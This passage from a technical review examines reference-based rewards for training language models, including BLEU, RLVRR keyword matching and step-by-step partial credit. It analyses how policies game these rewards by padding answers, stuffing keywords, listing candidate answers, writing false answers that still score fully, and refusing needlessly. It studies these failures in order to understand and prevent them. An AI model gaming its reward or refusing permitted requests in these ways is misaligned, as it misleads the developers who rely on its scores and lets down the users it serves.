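| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

All three started as base models, although Llama was first trained by imitation on the full collection. Training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the 7B model, but was 2.4 points behind on the 3B model. Imitation did better than BLEU on both Qwen models with the same number of training steps. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because imitation then goes through the same examples nine times and GRPO spends much of its time generating rollouts. But a developer who already has the references could reasonably try imitation first.

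Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so they suggest that the answers were roughly equal in quality, not that the raters preferred the BLEU-trained model's.

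The results for factual accuracy were more encouraging. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. On short questions about current facts, search results supported 63.9% of the BLEU-trained model's claims and 56.0% of the reward-model-trained model's. The two models' combined scores for precision and recall were almost identical on those questions, and the BLEU-trained model scored 2.0 and 3.7 points higher on two sets of longer answers. VeriScore doesn't check whether the claims answer the question.

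They also combined BLEU with ROUGE-L, a summarization metric based on the longest common subsequence of words. ROUGE-L focuses on recall, so it is closer to a coverage reward than BLEU is. With five references per prompt and 1,000 prompts, the combination averaged 41.6, against 44.2 for BLEU alone, so including recall didn't help in this one comparison.

### Why do the two papers disagree about BLEU?

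Jiang and colleagues found that training with BLEU worked much worse than training with a reward model, by 5.7 points on the 7B base model, and that it made Llama worse. Their benchmarks differ from those of Chang and colleagues, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because both papers used the original Arena-Hard with the same judge. On that benchmark, BLEU trailed the reward model by 0.5 points in Chang and colleagues' paper (29.3 against 29.8) and by 9.4 points in Jiang and colleagues' paper (44.1 against 53.5).

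The choice of prompts probably accounts for some of the gap. In a smaller experiment on the 7B model with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues got an average of 45.3 by training with BLEU on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which was worse than no training. Training with the reward model gave 44.1 at this scale. Jiang and colleagues sampled their prompts at random, which was already known to make BLEU less effective.

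The choice of references also affects the result. On the same 1,000 hard prompts, the model trained with Claude's answers as references scored 42.4, while the one trained with Gemini's scored 34.6, about the same as the untrained model. Gemini's references were more than twice as long, at roughly 670 tokens compared with 300. Chang and colleagues suspect that in long texts the many *n*-grams that don't match outweigh the informative ones. The extra references for RLVRR averaged 652 tokens, about as long as Gemini's. However, Jiang and colleagues let the policy write up to 1,024 tokens, while Chang and colleagues stopped it at 512, so long references may have done less harm in Jiang's setup. They also used a newer reward model, which would have widened the gap.

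This leaves open whether keywords are better than whole-text overlap. RLVRR won by 7.3 and 8.2 points on the Qwen base models, with random prompts and probably long references. Neither group tried keywords on hard prompts with shorter, partly human-written references, where BLEU did best. The BLEU runs by Jiang and colleagues are a partial outside test of BLEU as a reward, whereas RLVRR's results so far come only from the group that designed it, on models that date from 2024.

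### Covering the steps of a solution

A right-or-wrong reward for mathematics teaches the policy nothing if every rollout is wrong. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give partial credit for intermediate results. A language model extracts "reasoning points" from a reference solution, such as a lemma or the value of an unknown. An LLM grader then counts how many of them the rollout has reached:

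$$\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{point } i \text{ reached in } s]$$

Here *s* is the rollout up to some moment. The program normally divides the rollout into four equal-length chunks and rewards each chunk for how much it increases *φ*. Different parts of the same rollout can therefore get different advantages, unlike in ordinary GRPO.

Rewarding a plain count of the points reached could favor the wrong behavior. Suppose a solution has five points, the last of which is the answer. A rollout that reaches the first four and then fails would get 4, while one that finds a quicker route from the first point to the answer would get 2. Fu and colleagues prevent this by also marking a point as reached once the rollout has reached everything that depends on it. Since every point leads to the answer, a correct answer always earns all five. They prove that the best policies under this reward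 are the same as under a right-or-wrong reward, provided some policy can reach the answer every time. The guarantee doesn't carry over to coverage rewards for open-ended tasks, such as explaining the seasons, because these have no final answer that could earn every point.

The benefit of partial credit should grow with the length of the problem. If a problem has 24 independent steps and the policy gets each right 80% of the time, only about one rollout in 212 is entirely correct. The average rollout still gets about 19 steps right, so partial credit lets the algorithm compare rollouts that are not entirely correct.

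Fu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems of adjustable length. These are the success rates of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters after training:

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Right or wrong | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
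| Points, scored by chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

A right-or-wrong reward did slightly better than scoring by chunk on short problems, but on 16-step problems its success rate was only a fifth as high.

Fu and colleagues got this result by combining the reward for covering points with a right-or-wrong reward. Without the right-or-wrong reward, the 24-step result fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model. They say this reward helps the policy learn to format its answer and finish within the token limit. They also had to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because the success rate was only 7.1% with the division. Since the division magnifies small differences in score, it may be particularly harmful when an LLM grader's count is off by a point or two.

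Results on real mathematics problems were mixed. A 4B model trained on the Polaris problem set solved 53.5% of the AIME 2025 competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 51.0% before training and 56.0% after ordinary GRPO. On HMMT 2025, another competition, it solved 37.9%, compared with 35.4% after ordinary GRPO.

The clearest gain was on problems that the starting model almost never solved. Fu and colleagues limited rollouts during training to 4,096 tokens, too few for that model to solve any of these problems, so all the training signal came from the points. With four times as many tokens at test time, the model trained on points solved 3.5% of the problems on one attempt and 14.8% at least once in eight attempts. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 0.4% and 2.3%, the same as the untrained model.

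When the reward counted points only if they came in the reference's order, the single-attempt rate dropped to 0.04%. RLVRR also rewards order, but only among the few keywords of one key point. Requiring the reference's order across a whole solution penalizes any other valid approach, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the policy may be unable to produce some of the reference's steps.

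## How does a model game keyword matching?

The easiest way for a policy to match more keywords is to write more. Extra text never lowers the score under direct matching, and it lowers the score under ordered matching only when it repeats or misplaces keywords.

### Why longer answers score higher

Suppose a rollout *y* contains some of the keywords in the list *K*, and the policy adds another passage *t* at the end. Every keyword in *y* is still there, so

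$$r_{\text{direct}}(y + t) \ge r_{\text{direct}}(y)$$

The size of the gain depends on the keywords that were missing. If *U* is the set of missing keywords and *p_k* is the probability that the new passage contains keyword *k*, the expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in U} p_k$$

Any passage with some chance of containing a missing keyword therefore pays on average, even if it is irrelevant or false.

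The seasons question has five keywords: *axis*, *tilted*, *steeper angle*, *longer days* and *distance*. An answer with all of them except *distance* scores 0.8. If a sentence of loosely related material has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning distance, adding it raises the score by 0.02 on average. Ten such sentences, if independent, have a 65% chance of including the word at least once and raise the score by 0.13 on average.

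Some rollouts happen to be longer than others, and the longer ones contain a required keyword more often. GRPO therefore reinforces them, including their padding, so the policy can learn to pad its answers without reasoning about the keyword matching.

The incentive to lengthen an answer disappears once it contains every keyword, but direct matching gives no reason to shorten it again. A maximum length or GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model may do so. That penalty probably discourages a bare list of words more than fluent padding, because the original model would seldom write such a list. Training is therefore more likely to produce wordy prose than a list.

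### What ordered matching penalizes

Ordered matching scores a key point by finding the longest common subsequence of its keyword occurrences in the reference and the rollout, then dividing the length of that subsequence by the larger of the two occurrence counts.

| Added text | Effect on the key point's score |
|---|---|
| No keywords | None |
| A keyword that lengthens the LCS | Rises |
| A repeated or misplaced keyword, when *m* is less than *n* | None |
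| A repeated or misplaced keyword, when *m* is at least *n* | Falls |

Filler without keywords is still not penalized. An answer about the seasons can open with a paragraph on the history of astronomy without lowering its score, as long as the paragraph never mentions an axis. Repetition lowers the score only after the rollout has as many keyword occurrences as the reference. An answer that contains "axis" twice but never "tilted" scores 0.5 on the key point about tilt, the same as if it contained "axis" once.

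Ordered matching makes random padding riskier, because a long digression may repeat a keyword that the answer has already used. It does not penalize a policy that uses each keyword once, in the reference's order, without explaining anything. For example, the list "axis tilted steeper angle longer days distance" scores 1.0 under both ordered and direct matching. If the list instead starts with "axis, axis, tilted, tilted", the rollout's sequence for the tilt key point has four items, but the LCS is still two. This halves the key point's score under ordered matching and does not change it under direct matching.

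A false answer can also get full marks: "Earth's axis is tilted, but that does not matter; neither do a steeper angle or longer days. Seasons come from the changing distance to the Sun." It contains each keyword once, in the right order, so both rules give it 1.0. It gets credit for the keyword *distance* even though it says the opposite of what the reference says about distance.

The scores in the table also average in the style score from the earlier example checks, which give half their weight to a length of 20 to 35 words. The filler in the second row is "This is a fascinating question that people have asked for centuries."

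| Answer | Direct | Ordered | Style | Ordered and style, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest answer plus filler | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bare list | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bare list with *axis* and *tilted* doubled | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| False answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The length check catches the list and the filler. The false answer has 26 words in two sentences and passes every check, so it gets the same reward as the honest answer. A true answer with one sentence too many scores lower than both.

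Models can write false answers that contain the right keywords even without a keyword reward. Jiang and colleagues print several models' replies to "Did Facebook corporation change its name?" The model trained with a reward model replied that Facebook did not, and that the rebranding of the parent company as Meta, announced in October 2021, never took place. If the keywords were *Meta*, *October 2021* and *rebranding*, direct matching would give this reply a score of 1.0. The RLVRR-trained model answered correctly. One example can't show how common such errors are, but if a policy sometimes makes them, GRPO with a keyword reward can reinforce them.

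### RLVRR with direct matching

Jiang and colleagues replaced ordered matching with direct matching in RLVRR and retrained the 3B base model. The table compares the result with full RLVRR and with a run that used only the style checks.

| Benchmark | Full RLVRR | Direct matching | No keyword reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 23.7 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 35.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
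| IFEval | 37.7 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| FollowBench | 51.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Average | 31.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

With the same keywords but without ordered matching, the model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no keyword reward. The model reached 27.0 with random keywords and ordered matching, so in these experiments the matching rule mattered much more than the choice of keywords.

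Jiang and colleagues say the collapse occurs because direct matching ignores keyword order and encourages the policy to write excessively long answers that contain more keywords. One would expect longer answers from the formula, but they publish no answer lengths for this run. Their length curves cover random rewards, BLEU, the reward model and full RLVRR, and their sample answers also come from other runs.

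The style checks complicate this explanation. Style still made up half of the reward in the direct-matching run, and the style checks usually include one on length. Suppose a prompt has ten keywords and a length check with a weight of 0.3 in the style score. Each extra keyword adds 0.05 to the total reward, while failing the length check lowers it by 0.15, so padding that fails the check raises the reward only if it matches more than three extra keywords. But the check only returns true or false, so once an answer is too long, making it longer doesn't lower the reward further.

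The run with direct matching and the run with no keyword reward also had surprisingly similar scores, less than two points apart on every benchmark. This could happen if nearly every rollout came to contain nearly every keyword, because only differences in style would then affect training. A programming error that disabled the keyword reward would produce the same pattern. The benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a plot of the content reward and answer length during training probably would be.

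It is also unclear which feature of ordered matching helped, because the rule accounts for both order and repetition, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version that limited repetition but ignored order. A model they trained with ordered matching and no style checks averaged 28.3, so ordered matching can work without any explicit control on length.

With full RLVRR, answers grew longer early in training, then shortened and settled at a stable length, while answers from the reward-model run stayed long. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that RLVRR resists reward hacking. It is reasonable evidence against runaway length, although the style checks may be partly responsible. A stable length doesn't show whether the model is giving false answers that contain the right keywords.

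### Padding in other training runs

Other groups have also seen policies pad answers to increase word overlap. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. One of their rewards was token recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's final answer. This is direct matching with every token as a keyword. The policy learned to fill its answers with irrelevant information, and when the developers penalized length, it listed candidate answers instead.

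A recall reward encourages a model to list candidates when it is uncertain. If the correct answer is one of five names and the model can't identify it, choosing one at random earns full credit a fifth of the time, while listing all five always earns it. Wu and colleagues also use token recall to score their benchmarks. Padding answers with extra candidates would raise those scores too, so a model that had learned to game the reward could appear to have improved.

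*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar case in which a policy rewrites users' video search queries. A separate model scores each video's relevance to the rewritten query, and the reward is higher when the videos the user clicked score above those the user skipped. The relevance model slightly favors videos that share words with the query. In a pilot, the policy began adding clauses that named several things the user might have meant. Clicked videos tended to cover more of these possibilities, so the extra words raised their scores slightly and hardly changed the scores of the others.

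The reward in *CoRe* also did not reflect the growing length of the queries. The program cut each query to a fixed maximum length before scoring it, because the live service did the same. Anything the policy wrote past the limit had no effect on the reward, so a run in which more and more queries hit the limit looked the same as a healthy one.

A reward that counts every occurrence of a keyword would be easier to game than direct matching, which counts each keyword only once. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded a model for the number of reasoning actions in its solution, but capped the count at 20 as a precaution against the model learning only to generate the keywords. The paper doesn't report what an uncapped count would have done.

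Training has also produced text close to a bare list of words. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with PPO against a learned reward model inserted words that the reward model scored highly into otherwise incoherent text. One answer was a largely meaningless mixture of technical and aerospace terms. The reward did not use a keyword list, so a policy can learn to do this from any reward that responds strongly to particular words.

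Rewarding recall encourages a model to add text, even when matching is by meaning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticize pairs of answers and rewarded it for covering the criticisms a person had made, as matched by another language model. When the reward was recall, the trained model wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell as the reward rose. The same incentive remains when matching uses synonym classes. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a model that listed many emotions to raise the chance of a match.

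A measure can be accurate before training and still fail as a reward, because training changes the answers being scored. Recall had looked like the best available measure when Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and compared several automatic measures with those labels. It agreed with the labels in 46 cases, more than any other measure, and precision with the same matching model agreed in 39. But the critiques came from a model that had never been trained on recall, so it had not been rewarded for padding.

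### Word overlap in questions about images

The most detailed figures on hacking under a word-overlap reward concern models that answer questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question about an image if the item was benign and refuse if it was risky. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, trained first by imitation and then with GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt and up to 256 tokens per response.

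The main GRPO training set has 649 items and the matching test set has 320. These are the "clean" sets, which contain only clearly benign or clearly risky items. Another pair of sets adds ambiguous items, for totals of 906 training items and 512 test items.

Yao and colleagues compared three rewards. Each starts from a behavior score, *b*, which depends on the item's label and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

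| Reward | Risky: refuse / answer | Benign: refuse / answer | Ambiguous: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +3.0 / −3.0 | −1.5 / +1.5 | +2.0 / +0.5 |
| R2 and R3 | +2.0 / −2.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

R1 looks only at this decision and at a few surface features:

$$R_1 = b + \text{reg}$$

All three rewards include a term, "reg", that subtracts 0.01 per word, subtracts 0.3 if fewer than 30% of the tokens are distinct, and adds 0.1 if the response is longer than five words.

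Yao and colleagues built R1 to encourage too many refusals. A wrong answer on a risky item scores 6 points less than a refusal, while a wrong refusal on a benign item scores only 3 points less than an answer. A policy should therefore refuse whenever its estimated probability that an item is risky is above one in three.

R2 adds word overlap with a reference response:

$$R_2 = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{\text{cov}} + \text{reg}$$

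Here "cov" is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. Yao and colleagues call this keyword matching, but the formula uses every word of the reference, including words such as "the". The formula is direct matching with a square root, which makes earlier matches worth more than later ones.

The length penalty is too small to keep padding from raising the reward. Suppose the reference has 20 different words and the response contains five of them. A sixth match adds 0.14 to the reward and each extra word subtracts 0.01, so the policy can write up to 14 more words to get that match without lowering its reward.

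R3 also rewards references to what is in the image. A large Qwen model had listed the visible objects, people and actions for each training image, about 19 on average. The formula is

$$R_3 = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{\text{cov}} + 0.5\,e - 0.8\,h + \text{reg}$$

The evidence term *e* is 1.5 times the square root of the share of listed items that the response mentions. The penalty *h*, meant to discourage made-up details, is twice the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the reference nor the image list. For refusals on risky items, R3 reduces both terms to 30% of their normal size.

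Both terms reward naming objects. Suppose a response has ten content words, five in the reference and five in neither list. If the policy adds the names of five listed objects, the evidence term adds 0.38 to the reward. The share of unlisted words also falls from a half to a third, which reduces the penalty by 0.27. The extra words lower the reward by only 0.05. Yao and colleagues give an example that lists an object without using it: "I cannot assist. The image contains knives."

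### How often the policies hacked these rewards

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each of the trained policies' responses was an instance of hacking, based on the image, the question, the risk label and the reference. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses it labeled as hacking. These are the rates on the clean test set.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
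| R1, decision only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2, with word overlap | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3, with image words | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Word overlap reduced hacking at every size, and the drop of about 17 points on the two smaller models is far too large to be sampling error. The judge also compared each response with one from the model before GRPO, scoring both from 0 to 10. Under R1, the 32B model's responses scored 0.64 lower on average than before, and 54.9% were worse. Under R2, they scored 0.22 higher, and 26.4% were worse. The smaller models' average scores also rose under R2, but 35% to 42% of their responses were worse.

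Yao and colleagues' R2 differs from R1 in both word overlap and behavior scores. On clean items, the change in behavior scores probably had little effect, because with those scores alone, the chance of risk at which refusing becomes worthwhile rises only from 33% to 36%. Most of the improvement therefore likely came from word overlap, which gives a refusal little credit when the reference answers the question. On ambiguous items, the score for refusing fell from +2.0 to −0.2, so the effects of the two changes are much harder to separate.

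Direct matching did better here than it did for Jiang and colleagues, possibly because the settings differed. Yao and colleagues allowed a quarter as many tokens per response, penalized every word, and used a task where the main decision was whether to refuse. Overlap with the reference is a decent indicator of that decision, even if it is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

The hacking rate may also miss keyword stuffing, because the judge's instructions describe hacking as needless refusals, short templates, and overcautious, generic or irrelevant responses, and don't mention added keywords. The judge might have labeled some keyword-stuffed responses as irrelevant, but the rate doesn't count those separately. The judge also used the reference as a guide to a good response, which could favor policies trained with R2 to resemble the references.

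### Does a reward for image words make hacking worse?

R3 had a higher hacking rate than R2 at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues conclude that an unreliable check on visual evidence is actively harmful and allows keyword stuffing that was not possible under R2. The second claim can't be right as stated, because R2 already rewards words from the reference, and R3 adds a second list of words to include.

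The differences are also small for a test set of 320 items, at 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 responses. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the four is convincing alone. All four are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if R2 and R3 were equally good and the comparisons were independent. The average difference is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5.

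The ambiguous test set gives somewhat stronger evidence, with the 2B model's hacking rate at 30.6% with R2 and 36.7% with R3. The 6.1-point gap is about twice its standard error. None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error. It seems more likely than not that R3 made hacking worse, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

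The cause is also uncertain, because R3 added the evidence bonus and the penalty on unlisted words at the same time, and Yao and colleagues didn't test either one alone. The penalty can subtract up to 1.6 points, while the bonus can add at most 0.75. A policy might score better by avoiding specific, correct words that are missing from both lists, and the resulting vagueness could count as hacking even without keyword stuffing.

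Yao and colleagues tested whether the checking method was to blame by replacing the two word-based terms with an LLM grader that can see the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with R2 to 8.5% with the grader version of R3. But that experiment used chart questions, while the keyword version used the safety questions, so the task changed along with the checking method. The grader also replaced the penalty on unlisted words. A fair test would run both versions of R3 on the same task.

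### Did training create the failures?

A high hacking rate doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the model may have responded that way already. Yao and colleagues try to separate the two with the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR):

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\left[\,\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\,\right]$$

*y*_RL is the response after reinforcement learning, and *y*_SFT is the response after imitation alone. The NRFR is the share of *y*_RL responses that the judge labels as hacking, counting only items where *y*_RL gets a higher reward than *y*_SFT. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacking, and the reward rises on 60 items, 30 of which have a hacking response. The RHR is 40% and the NRFR is 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward rose than across all items.

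The NRFR exceeded the RHR for both R1 and R2 on the 2B and 32B models. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures, but the formula doesn't establish this because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was already a failure. A needless refusal that becomes ten words shorter gains about 0.1 from the length term, so it can count as newly rewarded even though the failure is old. The result shows that a rising reward was a bad sign in those runs. Better evidence for new failures is that most of the 32B model's responses became worse under R1.

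Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test with an extreme form of string matching. The reward gives 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also deducts points for long responses and doesn't depend on whether the item is risky. Across models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the judge labeled 48% to 53% of responses as hacking after GRPO training. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, the rate was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower limits on each update, it was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model.

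They suggest that GRPO did comparatively well because its normalization weakens extreme rewards. But the normalization also magnifies small differences, so GRPO may have no such advantage when the reward is a coverage score between 0 and 1.

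## Does keyword matching survive paraphrase?

Keyword matching can give a correct answer no credit because the answer uses different words from the reference. This would matter less if the policy already used the reference's terms, or could learn them during training without making anything else worse. Whether a reworded correct answer keeps its score is therefore a separate question from whether training on the score narrows the policy's wording.

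### Rewording and reordering

The keywords for the seasons question are *axis* and *tilted* for the tilt, *steeper angle* and *longer days* for the light, and *distance* for the denial that distance is the cause. These three correct answers depart from the reference by increasing amounts:

- **Reordered:** "Because of its tilted axis, Earth has longer days and a steeper angle of sunlight in summer; distance is irrelevant."
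- **Inflected:** "Earth's axis has a tilt. In summer the days are longer and the Sun's angle is steeper. Distance makes no difference."
- **Paraphrased:** "Our planet leans to one side. In summer a hemisphere faces the Sun more directly and gets more hours of light. How near the Sun is makes no difference."

The table compares them with the reference itself and with a wrong answer, "The seasons change because the Earth's distance from the Sun changes."

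| Answer | Direct matching | Ordered matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reordered | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Inflected | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Paraphrased | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The reordered answer contains every keyword, but it has "tilted axis" where the reference has "axis is tilted", and it mentions the longer days before the steeper angle. Under ordered matching, the longest common subsequence for each of these two key points contains only one of its two keywords, so each scores 0.5. Ordered matching penalizes repetition better but is stricter about phrasing, and the order it enforces here is irrelevant to the explanation.

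The inflected answer is barely a paraphrase. It has "tilt" for *tilted*, "days are longer" for *longer days* and "angle is steeper" for *steeper angle*, and the program matches none of them. A developer could fix the first mismatch by reducing words to their stems before matching, but the other two need a rule that allows words between the parts of a keyword. The answer scores slightly higher under ordered matching only because *distance* is the sole keyword for its key point and so counts for a third of the reward.

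Both rules rank the complete paraphrase below the wrong answer. The wrong answer gets credit for *distance*, although it asserts what the reference denies.

### What GRPO does with a rejected paraphrase

Suppose a group of four rollouts contains one correct answer in the reference's wording, the paraphrase, and two wrong answers that name only distance. Ordered matching gives them rewards of 1, 0, 1/3 and 1/3. The mean is 0.417 and the population standard deviation is 0.363, so the advantages are:

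| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reference wording | 1 | +1.61 | +1.00 |
| Correct, paraphrased | 0 | −1.15 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | 1/3 | −0.23 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | 1/3 | −0.23 | −1.00 |

GRPO discourages the correct paraphrase five times as strongly as it does either wrong answer. Averaging in a style score, as RLVRR does, wouldn't change these advantages if all four rollouts passed the same style checks.

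The correct answer in the reference's wording still gets the largest positive advantage, so repeated updates should move the policy toward correct answers phrased that way. The result is worse if no rollout uses that wording. In a group of two correct paraphrases and two wrong answers, each paraphrase gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1, while each wrong answer gets a reward of 1/3 and an advantage of +1. A perfect reader's scores would reverse these advantages.

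How often this happens depends on how the policy words its answers. If a share *q* of its correct answers use the reference's wording and score 1, and the rest score 0, then correct answers average *q* and beat the wrong answers on average only when *q* is above 1/3. This is an extreme case, because most correct answers will contain some of the keywords and get partial credit. But it shows that a policy whose vocabulary is far from the reference's is at the greatest risk early in training, before it has learned which words earn reward.

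If no rollout in a group uses a keyword, that keyword adds nothing to any reward in the group, so GRPO can't reinforce it. If each rollout independently has a 5% chance of containing *steeper angle*, at least one rollout in a group of eight will contain it 34% of the time. At a 1% chance, that falls to 8%. Training therefore mostly reinforces keywords that the policy already uses occasionally, and it can take a long time to teach rare ones.

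### Do more references help?

One remedy is to score against several references with different wording. Suppose a second reference for the seasons question reads: "The Earth leans to one side. In summer a hemisphere faces the Sun more directly and has more hours of light. Being nearer the Sun is not the cause." Its keywords might be *leans*, *more directly*, *more hours* and *nearer*. The paraphrase then gets full marks for the tilt and the light, which raises its score from 0 to 0.67. It still gets nothing for the last key point, because it contains "near" rather than the keyword *nearer*.

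RLVRR scores each key point against every reference separately and keeps the best score, so matches with different references don't add up within a key point. If an answer says that sunlight arrives "at a steeper angle for more hours", it matches one of the two keywords in each reference, so it scores only 0.5 for that key point. If a key point has two keywords with three good wordings each, and either order makes sense, there are 18 ways to express it. With three references, at most three of them would get full marks.

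Using three references instead of one raised Jiang and colleagues' average score by only 0.4 points. Most of that gain came from IFEval, where the score rose from 36.1 to 37.7, or by about nine of its 541 prompts. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by no more than 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues describe the small decline with one reference as evidence that the method is resilient. It may also mean that the three references resembled each other, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them. References from people or from several models would better test whether variety helps.

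Chang and colleagues used varied references when they trained a 7B model with BLEU. The model scored 44.2 with five references per prompt. Using the same five sources separately gave an average score of 41.3, and the best of them, the original dataset's partly human-written references, gave 45.3. So several references seem to protect a developer from relying on one bad source, but they don't seem to improve on a good one.

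### Agreement with human preferences

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested how well BLEU predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and removed ties. They then had several language models write references for about 900 of the prompts, and measured how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score, which would happen half the time by chance.

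| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from the weakest model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, one in the introduction and one in the results. BLEU with five references came within a few points of both, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

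This is a good result for a measure that gives no credit for synonyms, but it doesn't show that BLEU is robust to paraphrase. When two answers are compared, wording matters only if it makes the better answer score lower than the worse one. Both answers usually differ from the reference in wording, so much of the penalty cancels out. Many of the worse answers also have flaws that reduce overlap, such as ignoring the requested format or getting a number wrong. The study can't show how many of BLEU's disagreements with users involved a good answer worded differently from the reference.

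The increase from one reference to five doesn't measure tolerance of wording alone, either. A single reference from Claude or GPT-4o already gave more than 72% agreement, and the sets of several references combined answers from models of different quality. The correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the difference in length between references and answers was −0.78, so a reference of the wrong length probably did more harm than one with the wrong vocabulary. BERTScore compares learned representations of words in context and so allows for synonyms. It should have done better than BLEU if paraphrase had been the main source of error, but it agreed with users about as often.

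Chang and colleagues compared six types of task on 18,219 examples, using Claude's answers as the references, and found that BLEU performed poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They think this is probably because equivalent expressions can look different, though the way their software splits up equations may also have contributed. They list mathematics and multilingual tasks as areas where BLEU is vulnerable to varied wording.

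### Correct answers that checkers reject

Mathematics also provides the best measurements of how often string-based checks reject correct answers. A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the known answer, using handwritten rules for equivalent forms. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier marks wrong. Rule-based matching should be easy here, because final answers are much shorter than explanations and mathematical equivalence is more precise than sameness of meaning in ordinary language.

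Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used verifiers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o judged which responses were correct, and its judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. The answers that the verifiers accepted were almost always right, but the strictest verifier accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and the other two accepted about 93%. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another wrote out the formula for choosing four items from *n* where the reference used the standard symbol.

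The verifiers did much worse on a dataset that also covers subjects such as physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms. They accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers. Explanations of several sentences vary even more, so keyword matching probably misses much of their correct content, although a coverage reward can give partial credit where a verifier gives none.

Some failures have trivial causes that better programming can fix. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was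 supposed to handle.

Even in mathematics, where answers are easier to match than ordinary language, a verifier can reject many correct responses. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the 226,000 that a common verifier had marked wrong despite correct formatting. Two language models rechecked these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with only one. The 87,000 are roughly 9% of all the responses generated; the abstract gives the share as over 38% of all responses, but that figure applies only to the rejected ones.

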